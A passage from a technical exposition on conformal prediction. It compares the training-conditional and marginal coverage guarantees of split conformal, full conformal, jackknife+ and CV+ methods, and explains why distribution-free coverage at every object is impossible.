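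(1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1−α)).

For α = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so the clinic needs at least 59 calibration patients. (0.95⁵⁸ is 0.0510 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485.) Marginal coverage of 95 percent needs only 19. The minimum for other targets is:

| Coverage target | Marginal | With 95% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
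| 99% | 99 | 299 | 459 |

With exactly 59 patients, the threshold is the largest error, so one unusual patient can widen the interval for everyone. With 93 patients the clinic can use the second largest error, and with 124 the third largest, which makes the threshold less sensitive to one unusual patient.

Hoeffding's bound is especially loose for small samples. Vovk notes that his recipe based on it works only if n exceeds ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which is 599 here. The rank must also be at most n, so the intervals are finite only with at least 639 calibration examples.

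### Converting one guarantee into the other

Suppose a method has a PAC guarantee with parameters α and δ. With probability at least 1−δ its miscoverage M is at most α, and otherwise M is at most 1. Its marginal miscoverage is the average of M, so it is at most

(1−δ)α + δ ≤ α + δ.

A 95/95 guarantee alone therefore ensures marginal coverage of only about 90 percent. This bound is nearly exact for a method that misses every patient in 5 percent of clinics and 5 percent of patients in the rest. Split conformal prediction does much better, with marginal miscoverage of 3.9 percent at rank 961, because an unlucky calibration set usually lowers its coverage by only a fraction of a percentage point.

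Going from marginal to PAC is harder. If all we know is that M averages at most α, Markov's inequality gives

P(M ≥ t) ≤ α/t for every t > 0.

With 95 percent marginal coverage, up to half of all clinics could have miscoverage of 10 percent or more. Bian and Barber describe the extreme case, in which a share α of training sets gives zero coverage and the rest give full coverage. Average coverage is still 1−α, and some other conformal methods can come close to this extreme.

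A marginal guarantee implies a PAC guarantee if the marginal miscoverage is at most αδ, since Markov's inequality then gives P(M ≥ α) ≤ δ. For 95/95 this means marginal coverage of 99.75 percent, which takes at least 399 calibration examples instead of 59. With 999 examples, the threshold would be the second largest error instead of the 39th largest, and with normal errors the intervals would be 58 percent wider than the standard split conformal intervals. Using the Beta law requires fewer examples and gives narrower intervals because it describes the whole distribution of M and not only its average.

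### Independence is necessary

Marginal coverage requires only exchangeable data, but the proof above used independent draws to get a binomial count. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that exchangeability is not enough for training-conditional coverage.

For example, a doctor on a ward with 20 patients picks 19 at random for calibration and predicts the outcome of the last one. The 20 patients are exchangeable, so the interval covers the last patient with probability 95 percent if no two errors are equal. But the calibration set determines which patient is left, so the coverage given that set is 0 if that patient's error is the largest of the 20, and 1 otherwise. So 5 percent of calibration sets give zero coverage, which is Bian and Barber's extreme case. The same would be true of a ward with 1,000 patients and 999 in the calibration set.

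### Sets for neural networks and other kinds of loss

Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) later brought the same guarantee to machine learning by another route in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*. They start with a neural network that assigns a probability to each label, then rescale these probabilities because large networks tend to be overconfident. The prediction set contains every label whose rescaled probability is above a cut-off chosen using held-out data.

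Park and colleagues allow the prediction set to miss the true label on at most k of the n held-out examples. They choose the largest k for which the binomial probability of k or fewer misses would be less than δ if the true miss rate were α. With n = 999 and α = δ = 0.05, k is 38. This is equivalent to using rank 961, since 38 of the 999 calibration errors are larger than the 961st smallest. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can be shown to be equivalent to Vovk's. They add an efficient algorithm and applications to image classification, object tracking and a simulated running robot.

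A general-purpose bound from learning theory would be a poor substitute. It subtracts √((ln(2n) + 1 − ln(δ/4))/n) from the allowed error rate. For n = 999 and δ = 0.05 this is 11.4 percentage points, so even zero errors would not meet a 5 percent target. The bound becomes usable for that target only at about 5,900 examples.

Coverage treats all errors alike, but some are worse than others. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the example of a brain scan, where the loss is 100 for leaving "stroke" out of the set when the patient has had one and 0.1 for wrongly leaving out "normal". They replace the miscoverage M with the *risk*, the average loss on future patients given the calibration data. A risk-controlling prediction set has risk at most α with probability at least 1−δ. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this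 is the ordinary PAC guarantee.

The method needs a family of sets that grow with a parameter λ, and a loss that never increases as the set grows. For each λ, it uses the calibration data to compute an upper confidence bound on the risk, which falls below the true risk with probability at most δ. It then picks the smallest λ such that the bound is below α at that λ and at every larger value.

Searching over many values of λ requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because the risk never increases as λ grows. Let λ* be a value at which the true risk is exactly α. If the chosen λ has a risk above α, it is smaller than λ*, so the confidence bound at λ* was below α, the true risk there. The bound therefore failed at λ*, a fixed value, and this happens with probability at most δ.

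Bates and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality only as an illustration. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial bound in every case. For other bounded losses, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little.

### Sharper formulas

In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) gives a short proof of Vovk's Hoeffding bound for ordinary coverage and adds an upper bound. If no two scores are equal, coverage is between 1−α−γ and 1−α+1/n+γ with probability at least 1−2e^(−2nγ²). The upper bound matters because intervals with far more coverage than intended are wider than necessary.

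He also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which accounts for the variance of the coin tosses. The leading term of the error is then √(2α(1−α)ln(1/δ)/n), which is much smaller than Hoeffding's when α is small. For n = 999 and α = δ = 0.05, Duchi's limit on miscoverage is 7.1 percent. A formula in Vovk's revision that also improves for small α gives 7.3 percent. Both are between Hoeffding's 8.9 percent and the exact 6.2 percent.

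The difference is larger for a 99 percent target. Hoeffding's limit on miscoverage is 4.9 percent, compared with the intended 1 percent, while Duchi's is 2.3 percent and the exact one is about 1.6 percent. The exact law is still better for the simple method with one threshold. Duchi's proofs are mainly useful because they extend to thresholds that vary with the object, where no such law is available. He also shows that the rate √(α(1−α)/n) is the best possible, up to a constant factor.

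### Safety certification

Suppose engineers simulate n runs of a robot and want an upper limit on b, the probability that a run is unsafe. The standard tool is a binomial confidence interval, such as Clopper and Pearson's (1934). Several recent papers have used Vovk's theorem instead. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this use of the theorem does not give valid safety guarantees.

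Their example has two calibration runs, with a score of 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. At the level they choose, the prediction set is {safe, unsafe} if both runs are unsafe and {safe} otherwise. By Vovk's theorem, coverage is at least 1−E with probability at least E². Suppose E = 0.5 and the true probability b of an unsafe run is 0.6. The set {safe} then covers only 40 percent of future runs, while {safe, unsafe} covers all of them and occurs with probability 0.6² = 0.36. This exceeds the required 0.25, so the theorem holds, but only because the method sometimes gives an uninformative answer. Whenever the set is {safe}, it is false to conclude that at most half of all runs are unsafe.

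This is a good warning against misreading the theorem, but it doesn't show that the theorem gives no confidence interval, because any confidence interval is wrong for some samples. Suppose the engineers conclude "b is at most E" when the set is {safe} and draw no conclusion otherwise. If b is greater than E, they are wrong with probability P(Bin(n, b) ≤ n−k), which is at most δ by the same calculation as in Proposition 2b. In the example they are wrong 64 percent of the time, which is below the δ of 75 percent. The rule is a valid one-sided confidence interval as long as they fix E and the rank beforehand. Coppola and Mazo point out that one of the papers they criticise did not fix them beforehand.

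It still makes sense to follow their advice and use a binomial interval, because it gives a limit even when some runs are unsafe. With 59 runs and a 95/95 target, the conformal rule supports a conclusion only if all 59 runs are safe. In that case the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is just under 5 percent, so the two methods practically agree. If two runs are unsafe, the binomial limit is 10.3 percent, while the conformal rule gives no limit.

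### Coverage for a given patient

The PAC guarantee applies to average coverage over all future patients and does not limit how low coverage can be for any one of them. Vovk remarks that split conformal prediction is "not example conditional at all". A larger calibration set doesn't change this. In the clinic with steady and variable responders, the half-width q settles at about 9.9 mmHg as the number of calibration patients grows. Coverage then approaches 95 percent over all patients, but 99.9 percent for the steady responders and 90.1 percent for the variable ones. Under a less favourable distribution, a group that makes up 5 percent of patients can have zero coverage with every calibration set, even with a 95/95 guarantee.

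## Methods that lack the guarantee given the training data

Split conformal prediction uses each example either to fit the model or to calibrate the intervals, but not both. A clinic with 40 labelled patients that sets aside 19 for calibration can fit its model to only 21, which usually makes the model less accurate than one fitted to all 40. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that a large calibration set leaves too little data for a good model, so the intervals are wide, while a small one makes their width vary a lot from sample to sample.

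Unlike split conformal prediction, full conformal prediction, jackknife+ and CV+ use every example both to fit models and to set the width of the interval. All three have marginal guarantees. But without further assumptions, only CV+ has a guarantee given the training data, and its guarantee is weaker than that of split conformal prediction.

### Three ways to avoid splitting

These methods have no separate calibration set, so n is now the total number of training examples. As before, k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉.

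*Full conformal prediction* tries out every possible label y for the new object x:

1. Add the example (x, y) to the n training examples and fit a model to all n+1.
2. Compute the model's absolute error on each of them.
3. Keep y in the prediction set if its error is no larger than the k-th smallest error on the training examples.

When y is the true label, the n+1 examples are exchangeable. If the fitting algorithm is *symmetric*, meaning that the order of the data doesn't affect the model, the model's errors on them are exchangeable too. The rank argument then gives marginal coverage of at least 1−α. In practice, one usually refits the model for each label on a fine grid and repeats this for every new patient, which takes a lot of computing time.

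*Jackknife+* fits only n models. For each training example i, it fits a model f₋ᵢ to the other n−1 examples and computes that model's error on example i, Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|. The interval for a new object x runs from the k-th largest of the n values f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the k-th smallest of the n values f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

Suppose three patients had drops in blood pressure of 10, 12 and 17 mmHg, the target coverage is 75 percent, and the model predicts the average drop in its data for everyone. Then k = 3. Full conformal prediction keeps a candidate label unless its error is the largest of the four, which gives the interval from 5 to 19. For jackknife+, the three models predict 14.5, 13.5 and 11, with errors of 4.5, 1.5 and 6 on the patients left out. Subtracting each error from its prediction gives 10, 12 and 5, and adding it gives 19, 15 and 17, so the interval again runs from 5 to 19. Split conformal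 prediction would need all three patients for calibration, leaving none to fit the model.

The older *jackknife* uses the same errors Rᵢ but centres the interval on the prediction of a model fitted to all n examples. In the example, it gives the interval 7 to 19. It has no distribution-free coverage guarantee at all. Barber and colleagues construct a case with zero coverage by choosing an algorithm that is always less accurate when fitted to n examples than to n−1.

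For jackknife+ with a symmetric algorithm, they prove marginal coverage of at least 1−2α. The factor of 2 comes from comparing examples in pairs. Take all n+1 examples, including the new one with its true label. For each pair, fit a model to the other n−1 examples and see which of the two has the larger error. If the jackknife+ interval misses the new label, the new example has the larger error in at least (1−α)(n+1) of its n comparisons. Call any example with this property an outlier. An outlier can fail to have the larger error in at most α(n+1) − 1 comparisons. If there are s outliers, they have s(s−1)/2 comparisons with each other, and in each of these at least one outlier fails to have the larger error. So

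s(s−1)/2 ≤ s(α(n+1) − 1), which gives s ≤ 2α(n+1) − 1.

Each of the n+1 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a miss is below 2α. Barber and colleagues construct an example in which coverage is at most 1 − 2α + 6√(ln n/n), so nobody can remove the factor of 2 without extra assumptions. In practice, coverage is usually close to 1 − α.

*CV+* reduces the computing time further. It divides the training data into K parts, or folds, of m = n/K examples each, and leaves out one fold at a time instead of one example. The formula for the interval is the same, except that each example's model is the one fitted without its fold. Jackknife+ is the special case K = n.

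| Method | Models to fit | Examples per model | Marginal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | those not in the calibration set | at least 1−α |
| Full conformal | one per candidate label, for each new object | n+1 | at least 1−α |
| Jackknife+ | n | n−1 | at least 1−2α |
| CV+ | K | n−m | at least 1−2α−√(2/n) |

### Vovk's open question

In 2012, Vovk proved the PAC guarantee for split conformal prediction but left open whether full conformal prediction has a similar one. He suspected that there might be no universal result and that different versions of the method would need different proofs.

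He later compared split and full conformal prediction on a public data set of 9,298 handwritten digits, using a nearest-neighbour method. The split version used 1,000 digits for fitting and 999 for calibration, the full version used the same 999 digits for both, and each was tested on 1,000 digits. Over 100 random draws with a 5 percent error target, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.95 percentage points for the split version and 0.96 for the full one. With a 1 percent target, the figures were 0.43 and 0.42. Coverage seemed to vary between training sets by about the same amount for both methods. But he tested only one algorithm on one data set, and a distribution-free guarantee for full conformal prediction would have to hold for every symmetric algorithm.

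### Almost no coverage for some training sets

Bian and Barber proved that no such guarantee exists. Let M again be the miscoverage given the training data. For any sample size n ≥ 2 and any distribution P whose objects have no atoms, there is a symmetric algorithm with which full conformal prediction satisfies

P(M ≥ 1 − 1/n²) ≥ α − 6√(ln n/n).

For large n, a fraction close to α of training sets gives intervals with almost no coverage. The same holds for jackknife+, with a different algorithm. These failures can occur however well behaved the distribution is, because the algorithm alone causes them.

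The proof divides the objects into many equally probable groups and numbers the groups like positions on a clock. It then adds up the group numbers of all the objects, starting over after each full turn. For example, patients can be grouped by the last two digits of their weight in grams, assuming all 100 values are equally likely. The sum on the clock is then the last two digits of the patients' total weight.

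Suppose every drop in blood pressure is between 0 and 100 mmHg. To predict the drop for a patient, a contrived algorithm adds up the weights of everyone else in its data. If the total ends in 00, 01 or 02, the algorithm predicts a drop of 1,000 mmHg, and otherwise it predicts 0. The algorithm is symmetric because the order of the patients doesn't affect its predictions.

Now run full conformal prediction with 999 training patients and a 95 percent target, so k = 950. The model's data consist of these patients and the new one:

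- **For the new patient**, "everyone else" means the 999 training patients. Their total weight is the same whoever the new patient is. With probability 3 percent it ends in 00, 01 or 02, and then every new patient gets a prediction of 1,000.
- **For a training patient**, "everyone else" means the other 998 and the new patient. This total depends on which training patient is left out, so its last two digits are spread over the whole clock. Only about 30 of the 999 get a prediction of 1,000.

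Full conformal prediction can ignore the 49 largest training errors. The 950th smallest error is therefore almost always an ordinary one of at most 100, and the prediction set contains only labels between 900 and 1,100. The set misses the label of nearly every patient.

This happens for about 3 percent of training sets. For the other 97 percent, new patients get a prediction of 0 and coverage is about 98 percent. Average coverage is 0.97 × 98 ≈ 95 percent, as the marginal guarantee requires.

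The share of bad training sets must be below α in this construction, because the number of training patients with absurd predictions varies by chance and must stay below αn. As n grows, this variation matters less, and the share can approach α. The constant 6 in the theorem is larger than necessary. For α = 0.05, the right-hand side is negative until n reaches about 174,000, although the weight example already fails for 3 percent of training sets with 999 patients.

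For jackknife+, Bian and Barber reverse this construction. The algorithm now adds the weight of the patient being predicted to the total weight of its training data, and predicts 0 if the sum ends in 00, 01 or 02 and 1,000 otherwise. When the model trained without patient i predicts for patient i, the sum always covers all 999 training patients. If that sum has one of the three endings, all 999 errors Rᵢ are small. But for a new patient, the sum includes the new patient and leaves out patient i, so about 97 percent of the models predict 1,000. The interval again lies far above every real outcome.

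### Why CV+ keeps a guarantee

For CV+, Bian and Barber prove a positive result. For every distribution and every algorithm, symmetric or not,

M ≤ 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m)

with probability at least 1−δ over the training data.

The difference comes from how the errors depend on each other. Given the model fitted without a particular fold, the m errors on that fold are independent draws from one distribution, like the calibration errors in split conformal prediction. In jackknife+, the model that gives the error on example j is fitted to data that include example i, and vice versa. In full conformal prediction, a single model fitted to all the examples gives all the errors. Because of this dependence, the perverse algorithms can make the training errors small or large together.

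The proof for CV+ considers a candidate label for a new object. For each of the K folds, let p be the share of the fold's m errors that are at least as large as the candidate's error under the same model, and let p* be the probability that a random new example's error under that model is at least that large. The CV+ interval contains every label for which the average of the K values of p is above α. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far a sample's distribution can differ from the true one. It implies that, in a given fold, p* exceeds p by more than t for some candidate with probability at most e^(−2mt²). The probability that this happens in at least one fold is therefore at most K·e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives t = √(ln(K/δ)/(2m)).

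Outside this event, the interval can miss the true label only if the average of the K values of p* is at most α+t. For the true label and any number a, each p* is at most a with probability at most a, but the probability that their average is at most a can be as high as 2a. For example, two such values could add up to exactly 2a whenever one of them is below 2a. The probability is never higher than 2a, so M is at most 2(α+t), the bound above.

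For α = δ = 0.05 and ten folds, the bound on the miscoverage of CV+ is 43 percent with 1,000 training examples, 20 percent with 10,000 and 13 percent with 100,000. For split conformal prediction, the bound is 6.2 percent with only 999 calibration examples. With one example per fold, CV+ becomes jackknife+, and its bound exceeds 100 percent, so it is uninformative.

Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, use a similar kind of independence for models that are updated as data arrive. Each new example serves as a calibration example for the current model before helping to update it. To decide whether to keep a candidate label, the method compares the candidate's error with that of every past example i, computing both errors with the model from just before i arrived. The candidate stays in the set if its error is larger in fewer than (1−α)(n+1)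 of these comparisons. An example influences only later models, so it does not affect the model used to compute its own error or those used for earlier examples.

This method gives marginal coverage of at least 1−2α for exchangeable data, whatever the training procedure. For independent draws, Cheng and colleagues also prove a high-probability guarantee given the training data that holds simultaneously at all times. A single training run serves both uses of the data, although the early comparisons rely on models fitted to very few examples.

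### Failures with ordinary regression

Bian and Barber call these algorithms extremely unrealistic, so they ran simulations with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Each training set had 500 examples and each test set 1,000. The objects had d independent, normally distributed features, with d = 125, 250, 500 or 1,000, and the labels were a linear function of the features plus normal noise with variance 1. The penalty was only 0.0001. They ran 200 trials for each d with a 10 percent miscoverage target, using half of the data for calibration in the split method and 20 folds for CV+.

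Linear regression with almost no penalty is very unstable when the number of features is close to the number of examples. The model can then fit the training data almost perfectly, but small changes in the data can change its coefficients a lot. Since the methods fit their models to different numbers of examples, they are unstable at different values of d:

| Method | Examples per model | Unstable at | Miscoverage given the training data in that case |
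|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 250 | d = 250 | close to 10% |
| CV+ | 475 | d = 500 | consistently well below 10% |
| Full conformal | 501 | d = 500 | highly variable, often well above 10% |
| Jackknife+ | 499 | d = 500 | highly variable, often well above 10% |

At the other values of d, miscoverage was close to 10 percent for all four methods. Testing on 1,000 examples adds a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, which is too small to explain the large differences between trials at d = 500.

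The theorem for CV+ is too weak to explain its good results, because with 25 examples per fold and δ = 0.05 it only limits miscoverage to 89 percent. Full conformal prediction and jackknife+ failed exactly where the regression was unstable, so Bian and Barber suggested that stability might be enough to restore the guarantee.

### What stability guarantees

An algorithm is *stable* if small changes to its training data barely change its predictions. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, measure this by adding s examples to the training data:

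β = average of |fₙ(x) − fₙ₊ₛ(x)|

where the average is over the training data and a new object x. In the weight example, adding even one patient moves the total to a random place on the clock. The prediction then jumps between 0 and 1,000 about 6 percent of the time, so β is about 58 mmHg.

Their theorem for jackknife+ widens the interval by a small amount γ at each end. Let c = (2β/γ)^(1/3), with models fitted to n−1 and n−1+s examples. For any symmetric algorithm and any s ≥ 1,

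M < α + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2·min(n, s))) + 2c

with probability at least 1 − 3δ − c. If predictions hardly change when s is large, miscoverage is close to α for most training sets, without the factor of 2. For full conformal prediction they prove the same bound, but there β compares predictions for an object that is in the training data of both models.

The proof uses s hypothetical additional test examples. The share of them that the interval misses estimates M well only if s is large, so stability to a single added example isn't enough for this bound. Liang and Barber then compare the original models with new models fitted to all the training and test examples except one. The errors of these new models are exchangeable, so about the right share of test examples have errors above the threshold. Stability ensures that the original models give nearly the same predictions as the new ones.

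As n goes to infinity, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the average effect of one added example goes to zero. The intervals then need only a vanishing amount of widening, and miscoverage exceeds α by at most a vanishing amount with probability approaching 1. Jackknife+ needs no widening if the density of the labels is bounded. That argument doesn't work for full conformal prediction, because its prediction set can consist of many pieces, and widening every piece could make the set much larger.

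Steinberger and Leeb had already proved an asymptotic result of this kind for the original jackknife, assuming stability and labels with a density. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) extends it to jackknife+ and shows that the two methods are asymptotically equivalent for stable algorithms. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* gives a similar result for full conformal prediction when the sets are slightly widened. Its guarantee holds for all values of α at once, so an analyst may choose α after looking at the data.

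### What stability costs

With a stability assumption, the guarantee is no longer distribution-free, because it depends on how the algorithm behaves under the unknown distribution P, and this can't be determined from the data. Liang and Barber cite Kim and Barber's result that any test able to certify stability without assumptions has little more power than random guessing.

Some algorithms are stable by construction. Liang and Barber prove stability bounds for nearest-neighbour methods and ridge regression when the data are bounded. The bound for ridge regression grows roughly as 1/λ² as the penalty λ shrinks, which is consistent with the failures when the penalty is near zero. *Bagging*, which fits many models to random subsets of the data and averages their predictions, makes any algorithm stable if its predictions lie in a known range. An analyst who uses bagging therefore doesn't have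 to assume stability, but fitting many models takes more computing time.

But the finite-sample theorem requires a lot of stability. To keep 2c at two percentage points, β must be at most γ/2,000,000. If the clinic widens its intervals by 1 mmHg at each end, its predictions may change by an average of only 0.0000005 mmHg when s patients join the data. The number s must also be large. Even with perfect stability, the theorem adds 4.3 percentage points to the miscoverage when s = n = 10,000 and 3δ = 0.05. For bagging with B models and predictions between 0 and 1, the bound on β includes a term of 1/√B, which is still 0.01 with 10,000 models. The theorem explains why stable algorithms work well with these methods, but a clinic could hardly use it to certify its intervals.

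### A faster rate for full conformal prediction

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove a sharper result for full conformal prediction under stronger assumptions. Replacing one of the n training examples may change any prediction by at most L₂/n, whatever the data. The density of the label given the object must also be at most L₁. Let L = L₁L₂. For independent draws from one distribution, the coverage given the training data then differs from 1−α by at most a constant times

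max(L, 1)·√(ln(n/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1−δ. Apart from the logarithm, this is the 1/√n rate of split conformal prediction. The bound needs no widening and no symmetric algorithm, and it limits overcoverage as well as undercoverage.

The stability condition is much stricter than one that only has to hold on average over data sets. A method that averages the labels of the 20 nearest neighbours doesn't meet it, because replacing one neighbour can change a prediction by a twentieth of the range of the labels, however large n is. The explicit bound also has large constants. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million training examples, it is still about 30 percentage points.

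### No method can beat 1/√n with simple sets

Could a cleverer method that uses all the data get closer to its target than split conformal prediction? For intervals, Liang and colleagues show that the rate can't improve by more than a logarithmic factor. Take any method whose prediction sets consist of at most J intervals, and suppose α is at most 1/2. Then there is a distribution with a density for which the average distance between 1−α and the coverage given the training data is at least of order

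min(1/√J, 1/√n)

up to logarithmic factors. For J = 1 this is 1/√n. Bian and Barber fix the distribution and look for a bad algorithm, whereas this result fixes the whole method and looks for a bad distribution.

Coverage above the target also counts as an error in the lower bound, so the bound doesn't rule out a 95/95 guarantee. Split conformal prediction achieves this guarantee with a target slightly above 95 percent.

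The limit on the number of intervals is necessary. If all drops in blood pressure are between 0 and 50 mmHg, a method could divide this range into 1,000 strips of 0.05 mmHg and keep the first 95 percent of each strip. If the labels have a reasonably smooth density, the resulting set contains very nearly 95 percent of them. It uses no data, so its coverage is the same for every training set. But the set is the same for every patient and rules out almost nothing a doctor would care about.

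## Why distribution-free coverage at every object is impossible

A patient who asks how far to trust his own interval wants object-conditional coverage. A clinic that knew the distribution P could give it to him. For a patient with object x, it would report the labels whose probability density given x is above a threshold, chosen so that these labels have a total probability of 95 percent given x. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, call this the conditional oracle band. It is the smallest set with 95 percent coverage at each object, and its length is finite however noisy the labels are. But a real clinic has to learn about P from a finite sample.

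Aiming for marginal coverage and small sets doesn't ensure coverage at every object, even when P is simple and known. In an example by Lei and Wasserman, the object and the label are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The smallest region of the plane that contains 90 percent of all examples is a disc of radius 2.15 around the origin. If C(x) is the slice of this disc at x, coverage is 97 percent at x = 0, 56 percent at x = 2, and zero for the 3 percent of objects that lie more than 2.15 from the origin. But because the object and the label are independent, the interval from −1.64 to 1.64 covers 90 percent of labels at every object.

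Lei and Wasserman therefore considered requiring coverage at every object, and proved that no useful method can guarantee it for all distributions.

### The theorem

Vovk adapted their result and gave the version below as his Proposition 4. Let α be strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every distribution P, a method has object-conditional coverage of at least 1−α at almost every object. A *non-atom* is an object that has probability zero under P. Then for every P:

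- If labels are numbers, P(C(x) has infinite length) ≥ 1−α for almost every non-atom x.
- If labels are categories, P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1−α for every label y and almost every non-atom x.

The probabilities in the two conclusions are over the training data and any random numbers the method uses. If C(x) consists of several pieces, its length is their total length. The objects can be points in any separable metric space, such as numbers or lists of numbers. Separability is a mild technical condition.

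When the labels are categories, adding up each label's probability of being in the prediction set shows that the set contains at least a share 1−α of all labels on average. A method that reads handwritten digits with a 90 percent coverage target would therefore have to include at least nine of the ten digits on average, however clear the handwriting.

Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the conclusion holds for every P without atoms, including distributions that are easy to predict. No method with 95 percent coverage at every object for every distribution can therefore reliably give narrow intervals, even when the data are well behaved. Suppose every patient's blood pressure falls by exactly 10 mmHg, and the clinic has already seen this a million times. If the objects have no atoms, such a method must still give the next patient an infinitely long set with probability at least 95 percent.

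### Probability 1 or probability 1−α

Lei and Wasserman's original Lemma 1 is slightly different. They define a non-atom as an object x₀ in the support of P, meaning that every ball around x₀ has positive probability, for which this probability goes to zero as the ball shrinks. The lemma says that if a method has object-conditional coverage for every distribution, then for any P and any such x₀,

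P( lim as r → 0 of ess sup over |x − x₀| ≤ r of length(C(x)) = ∞ ) = 1.

Here "ess sup" is the largest value after ignoring a set of objects with probability zero, so every neighbourhood of x₀ contains objects whose prediction sets are arbitrarily long.

The lemma gives this probability as 1, where Vovk's theorem has 1−α. A simple method shows that 1 is too high for coverage that averages over training data. With 20 training examples and α = 0.05, the method reports the empty set for every new object if the first training label is strictly larger than the other 19, and the whole number line otherwise. Each of the 20 labels has the same chance of being the strict maximum, so this chance is at most 1/20 for any distribution, and coverage is at least 95 percent at every object. But if the labels have a continuous distribution, the method reports the empty set for 5 percent of training samples,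 so the probability is 0.95.

Lei and Wasserman's proof assumes that coverage at x is at least 1−α for each training set separately. This stronger condition, which Vovk calls TO, fixes both the training data and the object. Under this condition, their conclusion holds with probability 1. Lei and Wasserman kept the same definition, lemma and proof in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression* (2014).

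### A region that the data miss

Suppose the object is a patient's weight, measured without rounding, and the clinic has 1,000 training examples. Take a range of weights that contains one patient in 100,000. If weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 kg, such a range is only about 0.4 grams wide near the average. The probability that none of the 1,000 patients falls in it is

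(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990.

So 99 percent of training sets contain no information about patients in this range. Their blood pressure might fall by 10 to 15 mmHg, like everyone else's, or it might always fall by exactly 70, and the data in those training sets would look the same either way.

Suppose a method has 95 percent coverage at every object for every distribution. Let P be the true distribution, and let Q be the same except that every patient in the range has a drop of 70. Under Q, the method must include 70 in these patients' prediction sets with probability at least 95 percent. The total variation distance between the distributions of training sets under P and Q is at most 1 percent. Therefore, under P too, the method includes 70 with probability at least 94 percent, even if no patient has ever had a drop of 70.

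The same argument works for a drop of 3 or of 3,000, and for every other range of weights. One can divide the population into 100,000 ranges with a probability of 0.00001 each and construct a different Q for each. Since the method cannot identify which range might be unusual, it must include 70 with probability at least 94 percent for almost every patient.

Smaller ranges bring the figure up to 95 percent:

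| Probability of the range | Chance that 1,000 examples miss it | Label 70 is in the set with probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.0000001 | 99.99% | 94.99% |

A larger sample doesn't help. A million patients would probably include about ten from the range with probability 0.00001, but there would still be a 99 percent chance that none came from a range with probability 0.00000001. Because no single weight has positive probability, there is always a range improbable enough for a sample of any given size to miss it with 99 percent probability.

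Marginal coverage avoids this problem because the clinic's average coverage falls by at most 0.00001 even if its intervals miss every patient in the range. A method can therefore miss tiny groups and still meet a marginal guarantee, but not a guarantee for each object.

### Vovk's proof

For numerical labels, Vovk turns this idea into a proof by contradiction. If the theorem were false, there would be a method with the required coverage, a distribution P, and a set of non-atoms with positive total probability such that, for every x in the set, C(x) has finite length with probability above α.

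1. **Find a region with short sets.** For each whole number m, collect the non-atoms x at which C(x) has length at most m with probability at least α + 1/m. Every object where the theorem fails belongs to such a collection if m is large enough. There are only countably many collections, so at least one has positive probability. Call it S, and let L = m and g = 1/m. For every x in S,

   P(length of C(x) ≤ L) ≥ α + g.

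2. **Shrink the region.** Keep only a part of S whose probability is positive but at most g/(2n). Vovk proves that this is possible by intersecting S with smaller and smaller balls around a suitable point. The probability of the intersection goes to zero because S contains no atoms. From here on, S means this smaller region.

3. **Replace the labels.** Let Q be the same as P, except that the label of any object in S is uniform on an interval of length W around zero. We choose W in step 5.

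4. **Compare the training data.** P and Q differ only on S, so their total variation distance is at most g/(2n). For n independent examples, the distance is at most n times as large, or g/2. Short sets must therefore still be common under Q. For every x in S,

   Q(length of C(x) ≤ L) ≥ α + g/2.

5. **Count the misses.** A set of length at most L contains a label drawn uniformly from an interval of length W with probability at most L/W. Under Q, the method therefore misses the label of a patient with object x in S with probability at least

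   (α + g/2)(1 − L/W).

   For large enough W, this is greater than α.

6. **Reach the contradiction.** S has positive probability under Q, and the method has coverage of at least 1−α at almost every object under every distribution, including Q. Its probability of a miss can therefore be above α only on a set of objects with probability zero, but step 5 shows that it is above α on all of S.

For example, suppose that a method with a 95 percent target and 1,000 training examples gives intervals at most 40 mmHg long for 99 percent of training sets, and that S has probability 0.00001. Under Q, the intervals in S are still at most 40 mmHg long with probability at least 98 percent. If W is 4,000 mmHg, such an interval contains the label at most 1 percent of the time. The method therefore misses at least 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 97 percent of the labels in S, so coverage there is at most 3 percent.

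When the labels are categories, step 3 gives every object in S the same label y. Suppose that under P the method includes y in its prediction sets for objects in S with probability at most 1−α−g. Then under Q it includes y with probability at most 1−α−g/2. Since y is the only label that occurs in S under Q, this probability is the coverage in S, which is therefore below the required 1−α.

### A prediction method as a hypothesis test

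Tibshirani and colleagues give a different proof, based on the theory of hypothesis tests, that also works when labels have a limited range. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on allowing impossible labels, such as a fall of 2,000 mmHg in a patient's blood pressure.

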